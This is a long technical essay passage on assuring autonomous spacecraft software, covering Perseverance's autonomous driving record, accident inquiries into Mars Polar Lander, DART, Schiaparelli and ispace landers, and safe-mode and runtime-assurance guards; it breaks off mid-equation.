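Perseverance had driven about 90% of its distance autonomously by October 2024, compared with about 6.2% for Curiosity, according to Robotics Center's *Perseverance smashes autonomous driving record on Mars* (2026). One reason is computing power. *Roving on the Edge*, by Maimone, Verma and colleagues, describes Perseverance's second processor, which has hardware that speeds up image processing. By May 2025 Perseverance had driven as far as Curiosity, about 37 km, in roughly a third of the time.

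Maimone and colleagues also say that Perseverance has driven over 90% of its distance autonomously. Their own breakdown by driving mode, up to December 2025, gives a lower figure:

| Mode | What the rover does | Distance | Share of total | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid all | Finds its own way around detected hazards and keepout zones | 31.9 km | 75.3% | 93 m/h |
| Guarded | Follows a path from Earth but stops if it detects an obstacle | 0.3 km | 0.6% | 91 m/h |
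| Unguarded | Follows a path from Earth without acting on its own map | 9.9 km | 23.4% | 82 m/h |

The 90% figure may include drives on which the rover mapped the ground while following a path sent from Earth, but Maimone and colleagues do not explain why it differs from the 75% figure. The 75% figure is better evidence about path choice because it covers only the distance on which the software could steer around obstacles.

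On 19 June 2025, Perseverance drove 411.7 m in one sol, 403 m of it in the "avoid all" mode. Before Perseverance, the record was Opportunity's 219 m, set in 2005. Perseverance has also covered 699.9 m in a single autonomous drive spread over three days, according to Universe Today's *NASA's Techno-Wizardry Grants The Perseverance Rover Greater Autonomy*. Uncertainty about its position kept it from going farther. For example, if its position estimate drifted by 2% of the distance, it could be off by 14 m after 700 m, and people would have to enlarge every keepout zone by that much.

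Perseverance can now correct this drift by matching its pictures to a map made from orbit. The matching runs on a commercial processor that engineers originally added to communicate with the Ingenuity helicopter. It is over 20 times faster than the rover's main computers, but its memory is not protected against radiation. Engineers found at least 46 faulty bits and wrote software to avoid the affected areas. They also run the calculation more than once and accept a position only if two answers agree to within about 10 cm. In the full test on 2 February 2026, the first run failed because of a memory error, and the next two agreed. Repeating the calculation is a good defence against random memory errors, but an error in the map would affect every run in the same way.

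### Stops, faults and changed limits

For two months in 2024, Perseverance could not use autonomous path selection. Its software did not let it climb slopes steeper than 16°, a limit that engineers had based on tests of a Curiosity-like rover in pure sand. That limit had been enough for nearly all driving on the crater floor, but the rover had reached steeper and rockier ground. The team showed with Monte Carlo simulations that it could safely relax some limits. Perseverance later became the first Mars rover to attempt slopes of more than 20° autonomously.

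That autumn, the rover tried to climb a hill called Summerland Trail. Planners had expected little trouble because the ground resembled places where both Perseverance and Curiosity had driven before. It was much looser, and many drives stopped because the wheels slipped too much, even after the team had raised the slip limits. The rover eventually got up by driving across the slope, sometimes backwards, towards firmer ground. At another site, slip exceeded 94% and the scientists gave up. The safeguards worked in these cases, but the climb showed that experience on similar-looking ground could mislead even practised planners.

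Failures can also be concentrated in a very small area, where the average success rate is a poor guide. Visual odometry on Perseverance has succeeded 99.83% of the time. Late in 2024, over three drives, the rover crossed 75 m of ground so featureless that the software failed to match its pictures 34 times, which was 42% of all its failures up to December 2025. Those figures imply about 81 failures in some 48,000 attempts, or one attempt every 0.9 m. If the spacing was similar on the featureless ground, the software failed there about 40% of the time, compared with 0.1% elsewhere.

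The team switched off the rover's usual response to visual odometry failures and required only one success every 20 m. This was reasonable because the ground was firm and the rover's design should let it free itself even after 20 m of spinning its wheels. The drive succeeded mainly because the engineers understood the ground well enough to change the rules.

Software changes also make it hard to treat these years as one continuous record. After Summerland Trail, the steering motors began to report faults on easy ground, which engineers traced to settings they had changed to prevent a different fault. In August 2025 the team installed an update with 14 changes to driving and positioning. Testing was unfinished because engineers had taken motors from the Earth-based rover for wear tests. The team first tested the changes that could not be disabled, and kept the other new features switched off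 until they had passed their tests. This applies stepwise authority to an update and seems a reasonable compromise.

More than half of the robotic operations team, 25 people, left between September 2024 and December 2025, and budget cuts meant that the mission replaced only 40% of them. Maimone and colleagues still call the period very productive. But the earlier driving record depended partly on specialists who knew when to override the software, and their successors will need time to develop the same judgement.

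### AEGIS and cheap mistakes

AEGIS, the rock-targeting software, has flown on the same three missions as AutoNav. It ranks possible targets by criteria set by scientists. On Curiosity, it often aims ChemCam, which fires a laser at a rock from a distance and analyses the resulting light. The team introduced AEGIS gradually, first having it do more and more of the steps needed to plan an observation, and only later letting it make the observation.

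Amini and colleagues cite a success rate of over 93% for AEGIS, compared with 24% for aiming blind. At those rates, AEGIS would produce about 69 more good targets in every 100 attempts. Even at 50% accuracy, it would be worth using whenever the alternative was to aim blind. A wrong choice wastes some time, energy and data, but scientists can usually choose another rock in the next plan.

The same accuracy would be disastrous for software that protects the vehicle. If driving software had a 93% chance of bringing a rover safely through each drive, the rover would have less than a 3% chance of surviving 50 drives. The evidence needed to approve AEGIS is therefore much weaker than the evidence needed to approve a landing or driving system, and AEGIS's good record does little to support approving such systems.

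Hobbs and colleagues warn that autonomy in the flow of data could bias scientific results. If AEGIS selected a disproportionate number of pale, smooth rocks, for example, a geologist who counted its targets might conclude that such rocks were more common than they are. The 93% figure measures only whether AEGIS found what scientists asked for, not whether its selections were biased in this way. Researchers can reduce the risk by recording which targets the software selected and which criteria it used.

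### What a good record can hide

Perseverance was still operating in early 2026, so none of its autonomous drives had ended the mission. If each kilometre is treated as independent, 31.9 km without a mission-ending failure shows with 95% confidence only that the rate of such failures is below about one per 11 km. Engineers have requalified the rover for up to 100 km of driving, and that bound is too weak to show that it will survive the distance. Confidence that it will comes mostly from tests, safeguards and an understanding of how the software works, and the distance driven adds a modest amount.

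The estimate also depends on where operators let the software drive. Suppose it fails on 0.1% of drives over easy ground and 5% over hard ground. Operators who use it only on easy ground will see about one failure in 1,000 drives. A new mission that used it equally on both would see about 25 in 1,000. Perseverance's speeds suggest that operators do favor easy ground when using the software. The rover has driven about 12% faster when finding its own path than when following one from Earth, although finding a path should take at least as much computing. The most likely explanation is that its planners took over on the difficult parts.

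Operators have sometimes used the software on difficult ground. *NASA's Perseverance rover sets record for longest Mars drive on autopilot* describes a boulder field called Snowdrift Peak, where AutoNav found a way through and saved the mission weeks. The climb out of the crater was also difficult. Dividing the driving record by slope, rock density and soil would show much more clearly where trust in the software is justified, and how few kilometres support each claim.

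There are also very few vehicles. Even if all four rovers had avoided a serious accident caused by AutoNav, the 95% upper bound on each rover's chance of having one would be 53%. Thousands of drives by one rover help reveal problems that vary between drives, but they reveal much less about a manufacturing difference or a mistaken assumption that affects the whole vehicle.

Near misses are harder to count than stops. A wheel may pass 5 cm from a sharp rock that the software never detected, and the log will show a normal drive. Perseverance's arm once stopped because a sideways force exceeded the limit by 1 newton, about the weight of a small apple on Earth. Engineers later raised the limit because it had not allowed enough for the rover's tilt and temperature. A team that counted only stops would record the arm's harmless stop but not the wheel's dangerous pass by the rock. Cichy and colleagues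 point out that spacecraft can store and send only limited engineering data, so evidence of a near miss may never reach Earth. Teams could improve the record by saving the smallest clearance, highest tilt and greatest slip on every drive, including successful ones.

### CADRE

In NASA's next major trial, CADRE (Cooperative Autonomous Distributed Robotic Exploration), three small rovers will map part of the Moon for about two weeks. People will tell them to explore an area, and the rovers will elect a leader, divide up the work, and replan if one runs low on charge. Kanjumba (2026), in *Exploring the Moon will require rovers that can think for themselves*, says this would be the first time NASA has operated several rovers beyond Earth as a single autonomous system.

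As of early September 2026, CADRE had not flown. It is due to fly on IM-3, a commercial lander mission that NASA planned to launch in late 2026. Intuitive Machines (2026), which runs the mission, aims to land at Reiner Gamma, a bright swirl on the Moon's near side.

Small rovers on a short mission are a relatively cheap way to test cooperation. A shared software mistake could affect all three rovers at once, so they are not three independent trials. A smooth mission might also leave the most interesting functions untested. For instance, if the first leader keeps working for two weeks, nobody will learn whether the others could replace it after a failure. Operators could test this by putting the leader into sleep mode partway through, preferably after the rovers have finished most of their mapping.

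## Failures and what inquiries found

Engineers learn little about rare accidents from years of safe operation. They can learn more from a lost vehicle, because investigators can trace the events from a sensor reading to the crash and ask at each step what would have prevented it. In the losses below, nobody on the ground could step in, so onboard software made the last decisions, and in most cases it did what its programmers had intended.

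### Mars Polar Lander

NASA's Mars Polar Lander reached Mars on 3 December 1999, and nobody heard from it again. JPL appointed a board to find out why. JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) concludes that the lander probably switched off its engines 40 m above the ground.

Each of the lander's three legs had a magnetic sensor to detect touchdown. The engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown, or the lander might tip over. The software therefore shut them down as soon as one sensor signalled contact in two consecutive readings, 10 milliseconds apart. But the legs unfolded at about 1,500 m, while the lander was still hanging from its parachute, and the jolt could briefly trigger a sensor.

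The designers knew that early signals might be false, so the software did not act on any until the radar detected an altitude of 40 m. But it stored them and never cleared the stored value.

| Moment | Sensor | Stored value | What the software did |
|---|---|---|---|
| The legs unfold at about 1,500 m | Briefly signals contact | Changes to "touchdown" | Nothing, because shutdown was not yet enabled |
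| The next minute | No contact | Stays at "touchdown" | Nothing |
| The radar detects 40 m | No contact | Still "touchdown" | Found the sensor healthy, enabled shutdown and stopped the engines |

The health check at 40 m would have excluded a sensor that was stuck on. This sensor had recovered, so it passed. The lander was descending at about 13 m/s, and without engines it would have hit the ground at

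$$\sqrt{13^2 + 2 \times 3.7 \times 40} \approx 22 \text{ m/s},$$

about nine times its intended landing speed.

The jolt could cause a false touchdown detection only if the signal lasted long enough to cover two readings. A signal shorter than 10 milliseconds never would, and one of 20 milliseconds or more always would. For a signal of $d$ milliseconds between those limits, the chance was $(d-10)/10$, so one of 12 milliseconds would have caused a shutdown about one time in five. After the loss, engineers twice unfolded the legs of a similar lander, built for a 2001 mission, in a chamber at Martian temperatures. JPL reports that the signals lasted 7.3 to 26.5 milliseconds and that in both tests at least one leg produced a signal long enough to stop the engines.

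The project had several chances to find the mistake:

- On 16 June 1997, a leg test revealed the false signals. Programmers reviewed the touchdown code two weeks later, but the engineer responsible for the sensors was not there.
- The system requirements prohibited any use of the sensor data until the lander was near the ground. Engineers left this sentence out when they transferred the requirements to the software specification, so nobody wrote a test for it.
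- On 4 June 1998, technicians unfolded the legs with the flight software running, but a wiring error kept the sensor signals from reaching it. They corrected the wiring and pushed on the footpads to check that the sensors worked, but they did not unfold the legs again.
- Engineers tested the software with a sensor that was stuck on. It handled this correctly, which gave them some confidence in the design. They did not test a brief signal.

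The last chance to catch the error came just before the landing. After NASA lost Mars Climate Orbiter in September 1999, JPL responded by having more than 50 senior experts build a fault tree for the lander's descent. The tree included a premature touchdown signal. The experts asked Lockheed Martin, which had built the lander, how the software handled such a signal, and they accepted the company's description of the design and testing. In assurance-case terms, they found the right defeater but dismissed it based on a description. Testing the claim would have required little more than sending the software a short signal.

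During a test of the 2001 lander, an engineer accidentally pressed the button that simulated touchdown too early, let go, and was surprised when the engines shut down anyway.

### DART

The Demonstration of Autonomous Rendezvous Technology (DART) launched in April 2005 to find an old communications satellite, MUBLCOM, and manoeuvre around it without help. It was unrelated to the later DART mission that hit an asteroid. Its designers gave it no means of receiving commands because they thought this suited a demonstration of autonomy. When controllers noticed that something was wrong with its navigation, they could not intervene.

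NASA's *Overview of the DART Mishap Investigation Results* describes what happened:

1. DART's main GPS receiver reported a velocity that was wrong by about 0.6 m/s.
2. The navigation software kept its own estimate of position and compared it with measurements. When the two differed too much, the software discarded its estimate and started again from the receiver's data, including the wrong velocity.
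3. The new estimate then drifted away as well, so the software reset itself about every three minutes.
4. The thrusters kept firing to correct errors that existed only in the estimate, and DART used far more fuel than planned.
5. To begin measuring its distance with a laser sensor, DART had to pass through an imaginary sphere 200 m behind the satellite. The sphere had a radius of 6.3 m, and DART missed it by less than 2 m.
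6. The laser sensor still gave an accurate direction. DART therefore steered straight at the satellite without knowing how far away it was, and hit it at 1.5 m/s. Its software had calculated that the satellite was 130 m away and that DART was backing off.

The resets continued because of a setting called the gain, which controls how strongly each measurement corrects the estimate. In a much simplified version, the estimate drifts by 0.6 m every second, and the software then removes a fraction $K$ of the total error. The error $e$ settles where

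$$e = (1-K)(e + 0.6), \quad\text{so}\quad e = \frac{0.6(1-K)}{K}.$$

The error settles at 5.4 m if $K$ is 0.1, but grows towards 59 m if $K$ is 0.01. Software that resets at 50 m would run indefinitely with the higher gain, but with the lower one it would keep resetting, and each reset would bring back the wrong velocity.

DART's engineers had lowered the gain shortly before launch because, after they corrected a units error in their simulator, a lower gain appeared to work better close to the satellite. Under pressure to keep the launch date, they did not test the change on the flight hardware and software. The investigators found that the original gain would have stopped the cycle of resets.

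The simulations before launch could not reveal the problem because the simulated receiver measured velocity perfectly. A change to the reset logic had made the receiver's velocity the starting point after every reset, but most of the team thought nothing used it. The engineers had not documented the change well enough for the people testing or modelling the receiver to find out. The receiver's fault was already known, but the team had never installed the existing software fix.

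DART also had a collision-avoidance function, which activated 83 seconds before the impact. It used the same navigation data as the guidance system, so it calculated the same wrong distance. The project had analysed what would happen if a navigation component stopped working, but not if one kept working badly. Scott Croomes, who chaired the investigation, told reporters that "there was not one single cause", according to *A Wealth of Errors Led to DART Spacecraft's Failure, Chief Investigator Says* (2006).

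### Schiaparelli

The European Space Agency (ESA) built Schiaparelli to practise landing on Mars before a larger mission, but the lander crashed on 19 October 2016. *EXOMARS 2016* (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017) reconstructs the descent almost second by second. It is the public report of an inquiry that Tolker-Nielsen chaired as ESA's inspector general.

The parachute opened at an altitude of 12 km and a speed of 1,730 km/h, according to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation makes progress* (2016). The capsule then swung so fast that it exceeded the range of the sensor measuring its rotation, and the sensor raised a flag. While the flag was up, the software treated the capsule as turning steadily at the highest rate the sensor could measure, although it was swinging back and forth.

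The engineers expected the flag to last 15 milliseconds. If the highest measurable rate was 180° per second, the software would have added a false turn of less than 3° in that time, which would not have mattered. If the flag lasted nine-tenths of a second, the false turn would have been about 160°. The actual error was about 165°, so the software calculated that the capsule was almost upside down.

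The parachute soon steadied the capsule, and the radar began to measure the distance to the ground correctly. To convert this distance $r$ into an altitude $h$, the software allowed for the tilt $\theta$:

$$h = r\cos\theta.$$

For a capsule 3.7 km up, an assumed tilt of 165° gives an altitude of −3.6 km.

The software compared the radar's measurements with its own estimate and found that they disagreed. Its designers had assumed that any disagreement would come from a radar error. But they knew the capsule could not land without the radar, so they had programmed the software to use it anyway if the disagreement lasted more than five seconds. It did, and the software combined a correct distance with a wrong tilt.

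Because the estimated altitude was negative, the conditions for the last stages of landing all appeared to be met, and Schiaparelli's software released the parachute and started the engines. The software was designed to switch the engines off when the capsule's energy, calculated from its altitude and speed, fell below a limit. An altitude of −3.6 km contributes about −13,000 joules per kilogram, while a speed of 100 m/s adds 5,000. The engines therefore stopped after three seconds, the shortest time the software allowed. The capsule then fell for 34 seconds and hit the ground at about 150 m/s.

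Before launch, some of the engineers' Monte Carlo runs had produced rotation of more than 150° per second, but nobody examined the worst combinations of conditions around those cases. The parachute model also left out how a canopy's area pulses at supersonic speed. When JPL ran its own, more detailed model for the inquiry, many runs exceeded the sensor's range. The project's testbed could not feed simulated rotation into the real sensor, so no closed-loop test included the sensor. After the supplier delivered it, nobody tested how it behaved beyond its range.

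More testing would not necessarily have helped. The project had cancelled a high-altitude drop test of the parachute, but the test would have been subsonic, and the inquiry concluded that it would not have revealed the violent motion at twice the speed of sound.

The inquiry recommended simple checks, for example that altitude cannot be negative and cannot change from 3.7 km to a negative value in one second. Curiosity's flight software contains many assertions like these. But when an assertion fails, a rover can enter a safe state and wait, while a falling capsule has to switch to another course of action immediately. The inquiry therefore also recommended backup ways of landing. The investigators believed that Schiaparelli could have calculated its tilt from the radar data and might still have landed softly.

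### A crater rim and smooth sand

The Japanese company ispace lost its first lunar lander in April 2023 and published its explanation the following month. As the lander crossed the rim of a crater, its altimeter measured a sudden increase of about 3 km in the distance to the ground. The measurement was correct, because the ground dropped away there, but the software treated the jump as a sensor fault, ignored the altimeter and continued with its own estimate of altitude. When that estimate reached zero, the lander was still about 5 km up. It kept descending slowly until it ran out of fuel, then fell to the surface.

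The rejection rule was a sensible precaution, and Perseverance's terrain-relative navigation also discards matches that look wrong. But a filter like this can permanently exclude a good sensor. If it rejects any reading more than 500 m from the estimate, then after a 3 km jump in the readings it rejects the first one, leaves the estimate unchanged, and so rejects the next one for the same reason. Engineers can avoid this by making the software recheck its estimate when the rejected readings remain consistent with each other. A faulty altimeter is less likely than a working one to produce a long series of readings that change as they should for a descending lander.

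ispace had moved the landing site after the critical design review, and its simulations did not adequately cover the terrain on the new approach. A simulated descent over a map of the real route would probably have exposed the problem.

Ingenuity, the helicopter that travelled to Mars with Perseverance, made its last flight in January 2024. It estimated its speed by tracking features in pictures of the ground. NASA reported that December that the helicopter had flown over sand ripples with too little detail to track. Most likely, its speed estimate became wrong and it landed hard while moving sideways, which broke its rotor blades. Perseverance's visual odometry has also failed on featureless ground, but a rover can stop or drive on for a few metres without it. A helicopter has to land, and it needs an accurate speed estimate to do so safely.

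It would be harsh to call this accident a failure of assurance, because NASA had planned up to five flights and it happened on the 72nd. The navigation system worked over the kind of ground it was designed for, but operators kept taking the helicopter to new places because it kept surviving.

A second ispace lander crashed in June 2025. The company concluded that the lander's laser rangefinder began giving valid measurements too late for the lander to slow down, and attributed the delay to the sensor's hardware. This makes the crash a weaker example of a bad onboard decision, so the comparison below omits it.

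### Comparing the causes

The table gives answers to three questions about each of the other five losses. Some answers are matters of judgement, particularly for ispace and Ingenuity, whose published explanations are short.

| Loss | Did the code meet a specification that was wrong or incomplete? | Did a late change escape retesting? | Did a plausibility check reject true data? |
|---|---|---|---|
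| Mars Polar Lander | Yes | No, but engineers did not repeat a test after a wiring fix | No |
| DART | Mostly no | Yes, the gain | No |
| Schiaparelli | Yes | No | Yes, though the software then used the data anyway |
| ispace's first lander | Probably | Yes, the landing site | Yes |
| Ingenuity | Probably | No, but it was flying over new kinds of ground | Not reported |

A faulty specification is the most common of the three. ESA's software specialists found that Schiaparelli's program performed as expected, and it even reproduced a harmless sign error in its specification. On Mars Polar Lander, the original system requirement was right, but the version that reached the programmers was incomplete. A check of the code against that version would have passed. This is the difference between verification and validation, and it limits what a proof could have achieved. Model checking would have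 found the stored touchdown signal quickly if someone had written down that the engines must not stop above the ground.

DART is the exception. Its requirements allowed the receiver's velocity measurements to be off by up to 2 m/s. The actual error was less than 1 m/s, so the receiver was within its limit and the navigation software failed to meet its own requirement. An ordinary test with a realistic receiver should have caught this.

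Late changes mattered in two cases. One was a change to the software, and the other was ispace's change of landing site. Rerunning tests only when the code changed would have missed ispace's problem, so a new destination for an autonomous vehicle should probably prompt the same retesting as a new software version.

The designers of both checks that rejected true data had decided in advance which source was more likely to be wrong. JPL's board publicly reported another example in 2000, 23 years before this weakness contributed to the ispace crash. Looking beyond the probable cause of the Mars Polar Lander accident, the board found that if the radar's velocity had disagreed with the lander's own estimate in certain ways, the software would have ignored the radar and tried to land without it, and would almost certainly have failed.

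Schiaparelli's designers avoided a permanent radar lockout by forcing the software to use the radar's data again, but that also failed. When two sources disagree, software needs further information, such as a third sensor's reading or a physical limit, to tell which is wrong. For example, Schiaparelli's radar could receive echoes only if it was pointing towards the ground, so the echoes it received showed that the capsule could not have been upside down.

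Another pattern is more encouraging because it may be inexpensive to fix. Someone in the project already had a result that pointed to the problem, which was a leg test on Mars Polar Lander, a known receiver fault on DART and a set of simulations of fast rotation on Schiaparelli. The result either did not reach the people who needed it or did not worry them enough. JPL connects this with staffing on Mars Polar Lander, where many technical areas each depended on one person and much of the development staff worked 60 hours a week.

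### What changed afterwards

The clearest documented change is a single line of code that resets the stored touchdown value to "false" at every reading. The diagram of the touchdown software in JPL's report labels it "missing from MPL", and engineers had already added it to the 2001 lander. The board also recommended fixing other known mistakes in that lander's software, including the one that could lock out the radar, and testing the software by deliberately injecting faults.

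NASA cancelled the 2001 landing but later flew the vehicle as Phoenix, which landed safely on Mars in May 2008. The success is consistent with the fixes having worked, but it does not show which of them mattered, and one landing is very little evidence about the failure rate.

JPL's board first recommended that the 2001 lander send data to Earth during its descent. Mars Polar Lander had sent none, because its managers had decided to spend money only on things that directly helped it to land. The board called this defensible for the project but indefensible for the programme of missions that would follow. Without descent data, the board had to consider 33 ways Mars Polar Lander might have failed, and could dismiss only two as implausible. Schiaparelli transmitted throughout its descent, so its investigators could determine when the sensor exceeded its range and when each decision followed.

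After DART, the investigators recommended that NASA verify and validate simulators as rigorously as the flight software they test, and that future rendezvous spacecraft have a collision sensor independent of their main navigation. They also urged NASA to finish the rules for systems engineers that it was already writing. NASA now has such rules, but the inquiry was only partly responsible for them. NASA's safety office doubted that a lack of rules was the problem. It said that the project had failed to follow existing requirements, and suggested independent audits.

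NASA did not accept all of the investigators' conclusions. They partly blamed the accident on a type of contract that left most design decisions to the company, and wanted NASA to use it only for early concepts. NASA's exploration directorate replied that such contracts were workable with proper peer review and management. The investigators' concern about oversight was reasonable, since managers had ruled that examining raw test data was outside the job of NASA's own monitoring team. But the directorate could reasonably answer that this was a staffing decision, which a different contract alone would not have changed.

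ESA's next lander was to use a different rotation sensor, according to Astronomy Now's *Probe into crash of ESA lander recommends more checks*. Tolker-Nielsen still warned the project to check the new sensor's limits and to make the design tolerate rotation beyond them. He also suggested asking NASA to check the parachute model independently. In 2022, ESA ended its cooperation with Russia, which was building the lander. The lander never flew, so nobody knows whether the changes would have been enough.

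### The limits of inquiries

Inquiries often have little evidence to work with. When the Remote Agent deadlocked in 1999, its spacecraft was healthy and engineers found the cause the same day, but engineers cannot query a crashed lander. The case against Mars Polar Lander's touchdown software is strong, because the software had the fault and most leg tests produced signals long enough to trigger it. But no flight data confirm that the lander descended to an altitude of 40 m. Some inquiries also publish only part of what they found. NASA withheld the full DART report because of export restrictions, and companies such as ispace investigate their own failures.

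Inquiries also work backwards from a known outcome, which makes the causes look more obvious than they were. Suppose 80% of lost missions were under heavy schedule pressure. An inquiry might reasonably list that pressure as a cause each time, but if 80% of successful missions were under the same pressure, it would not help predict which missions will fail. Inquiries rarely make this comparison because boards are not convened to study successful missions. Technical causes are easier to support because investigators can test them. They could show by simulation that DART's original gain would have broken the cycle of resets, but they could not run the project again with a later launch date.

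The same problem hides weaknesses in vehicles that survive. According to Tolker-Nielsen, Schiaparelli would probably have landed if the sensor's flag had lasted only 15 milliseconds. Nobody would then have questioned the parachute model or the missing check on altitude, and the next lander would have inherited both after a successful flight.

Mars Polar Lander had a second serious software fault that was discovered only because the mission failed. If the main radio receiver broke during the descent, the software was supposed to switch to the backup after a period without commands. But the timer for that period would not start until a command arrived through the broken receiver. A separate sequence would have switched receivers a few days later, so the fault might only have alarmed the operators. Tests before launch missed the fault because the testers sent the lander a command after each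 simulated landing, which started the timer.

Project teams can look for such weaknesses without waiting for a crash. They could review the data from a successful landing as an inquiry board would, checking which readings came close to a limit and which predictions were wrong. Perseverance's engineers did part of this when they compared their predicted landing errors with the real ones. Schiaparelli's designers would have found it especially useful to know how fast earlier capsules had swung under their parachutes, which NASA had already measured.

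## Safe mode and runtime assurance

Schiaparelli and DART both had onboard checks that misfired. Engineers still depend on such checks because having them reduces how much must be proven about the rest of the software. If a simple guard always keeps the vehicle safe, the complicated decision-making software has to be useful but doesn't have to be proven safe.

By the formula for clean runs, a project that wants to show fewer than one loss in 100,000 drives would need about 300,000 clean runs if it tested the driving software alone. With a guard, the team could show that the driving software gives an unsafe command on fewer than 1 drive in 100, which takes about 300 clean runs, and that the guard misses fewer than 1 unsafe command in 1,000, which takes about 3,000. Engineers can test the guard quickly by sending it unsafe commands on purpose. But they can multiply the two rates only if the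 guard catches the driving software's own mistakes at least as well as the ones they invented. A sensor that misleads both the driving software and the guard would break this condition.

Hobbs, Mote and colleagues point out in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) that a guard is no harder to verify when the controller behind it is more complex, and that engineers need not verify it again when the controller changes. This would suit a rover that receives new software for years. They add that a team still needs some confidence in the controller, because one that constantly triggers the guard gets little done.

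### How fault protection works

Fault protection is the oldest guard on most spacecraft. Suppose an instrument on an orbiter develops a short circuit:

1. **Detect.** A monitor finds that the total current has been above its limit for five readings in a row. Waiting for several readings avoids reacting to a single bad one.
2. **Isolate.** The software compares the current in each circuit and identifies the instrument.
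3. **Respond.** It switches the instrument off. If the current stays high, it tries broader responses, ending with safe mode.
4. **Call Earth.** It records what happened and reports it, then waits for instructions if it has entered safe mode.

Engineers usually choose fault responses by working through a list of possible failures. *Reliability Engineering and Fault Management to Create Resilient Space Systems* (2019), from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), describes a design that relied heavily on failure modes and effects analysis, which assigned each failure a severity level. APL's *Intelligent Space Systems* adds that the laboratory's engineers can give a spacecraft new responses without restarting it, which helps as the vehicle ages. A list of failures covers broken parts much better than bad decisions, so a planner needs other safeguards.

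Safe mode has to work even when the software cannot isolate the fault. According to NASA's *Fault Protection*, it should leave the hardware in a safe state and keep a radio link open in both directions, with some exceptions for transmissions to Earth. The spacecraft ends its stored command sequence and switches off whatever it does not need. It also turns to keep its temperature stable and, if it has solar panels, to give them enough light.

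Restarting the computer is another common response, but NASA warns that it often does not fix errors in logic or data. NASA recommends backup software that is simpler than the main program and differs from it, especially in its requirements and tests.

### What safe mode costs

Safe mode protects the vehicle by suspending its normal work. Pujari, Imken and Lightsey (2019), in *Exploration of Safing Event Models for Interplanetary Spacecraft*, used a JPL database of 240 entries into safe mode by 21 spacecraft, starting with Galileo, which launched in 1989. They fitted curves to the recovery times and the times between entries. The curves give an 80% chance that the next entry comes within 400 days and a 71.5% chance that recovery takes no more than 72 hours.

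The same curves imply an average of about 245 days between safe mode entries and 56 hours per recovery, so a typical spacecraft would lose about 1% of its time. Recovery includes waiting for the next scheduled contact, finding the cause and sending commands. A second curve, which fits the recovery times better, treats about 5% of them as a separate group lasting around nine days. A telescope might lose a few observations during a recovery, but a spacecraft like Dawn, which had to thrust almost continuously, could fall weeks behind.

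These averages combine very different missions, and Pujari and colleagues left out cases where one entry into safe mode led to another. The averages are more useful for planning time margins than for predicting how a particular vehicle will behave.

### When the vehicle cannot stop

Safe mode works only if the vehicle can safely wait for instructions. Suppose a spacecraft arriving at Mars has to slow down by 1,000 m/s in a 30-minute engine burn, and needs to lose at least 800 m/s for the planet to capture it. If fault protection stops the engine after ten minutes, the spacecraft will have lost only about 333 m/s and will fly past. A signal to Earth and back can take over 40 minutes, longer than the whole burn, and operators would also need time to diagnose the fault, so the spacecraft has to restart the engine by itself, if necessary from a spare computer.

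A lander has even less time. If it is 3 km above the ground and falling at 100 m/s, it has 30 seconds before impact and cannot stop and wait. A response that normally protects a component can then destroy the vehicle. For example, switching off an overheating engine would cause the lander to crash.

JPL has separate design rules for orbit insertion and for entry, descent and landing. For these phases, engineers typically disable fault responses that would end the sequence and program the vehicle to continue with whatever still works. Perseverance, for example, could have landed without its vision system. Proving that such a fallback works is harder than proving that a spacecraft can point at the Sun, because the vehicle still has to complete a difficult orbit insertion or landing, but with less equipment.

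### Switching and filtering

Runtime assurance applies the same idea to a controller's decisions by having a trusted filter check each command before the vehicle carries it out. *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (2021) describes how this separates the controller, which is designed for performance, from the filter, which only enforces safety.

A switching guard passes on the main controller's commands while they are safe. If the next command would leave the backup controller too little margin to save the vehicle, the guard switches control to the backup. Some guards return control to the main controller as soon as the danger has passed, while others wait for a separate condition, such as an operator's approval. Safe mode is a switching guard that normally waits for operators before returning control.

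A filtering guard instead changes the command as little as possible. If a planner commands 0.3 m/s and the highest safe speed is 0.25 m/s, the filter reduces the command to 0.25 m/s. Filtering usually interrupts the mission less than switching does, and it avoids repeated jumps between controllers, which can wear out motors. However, it needs more computing and a mathematical description of what is safe.

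Both kinds of guard must prevent states that will lead to danger, as well as states that are already dangerous. For example, a spacecraft 1 m from another may be moving too fast to stop in time. Hobbs and colleagues describe two ways to recognise such states. Engineers can work out a formula for them in advance, or the guard can simulate the backup manoeuvre during flight and check that it still ends safely. Simulation works better for complicated vehicles, but long predictions are more sensitive to errors in the model.

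The manoeuvre also has to end somewhere the vehicle can stay. A rover can park, while a spacecraft near another one can rely on orbital motion to keep it at a safe distance. Hobbs and colleagues simulated a 50 kg spacecraft that had to stay at least 500 m from its target. One option was to end on an ellipse on which the spacecraft would drift around the target once per orbit without firing its thrusters.

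### The stopping distance

Suppose a spacecraft approaches another at 0.2 m/s and can brake at 0.01 m/s². From speed $v$ with braking $a$, it needs

$$\frac{v^2}{2a} = \frac{0.2^2}{2 \times 0.01} = 2 \text{ m}$$

to stop. If the guard takes 5 seconds to react and the speed stays constant during that time, the spacecraft travels another metre. The guard must therefore act when the target is still 3 m away.

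This guarantee depends on the measured distance. If the sensor reads 0.5 m too long, the guard will act when the true distance is only 2.5 m. The spacecraft uses 1 m while the guard reacts and has 1.5 m left for braking, so it hits the target at

$$\sqrt{0.2^2 - 2 \times 0.01 \times 1.5} = 0.1 \text{ m/s}.$$

Engineers can restore the guarantee by adding the largest possible error to the trigger distance. Errors in speed and braking need margins too:

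| What the guard allows for | Trigger distance |
|---|---|
| No errors | 3.0 m |
| A distance reading up to 0.5 m too long | 3.5 m |
| A true speed up to 10% above the reading | 3.5 m |
| Thrusters up to 20% weaker than expected | 3.5 m |
| All three | 4.6 m |

The guarantee holds only if the errors stay within these limits. If distance errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.2 m, about 0.6% of readings will overstate the distance by more than 0.5 m, so the guarantee is only probabilistic. When DART hit its target, its software estimated that the target was 130 m away, an error that no practical margin would have covered.

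### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function measures the remaining safety margin. A filter based on this function limits how fast the vehicle can use up that margin, and tightens the limit as the margin shrinks, so that the margin never falls below zero.

Let $x$ be the vehicle's state, such as its distance and speed, and let $u$ be the command. The function $h(x)$ is zero or positive in the safe states. In each of them, the vehicle must have at least one available command that satisfies

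$$\dot{h}(x,u) \ge -\gamma h(x),$$

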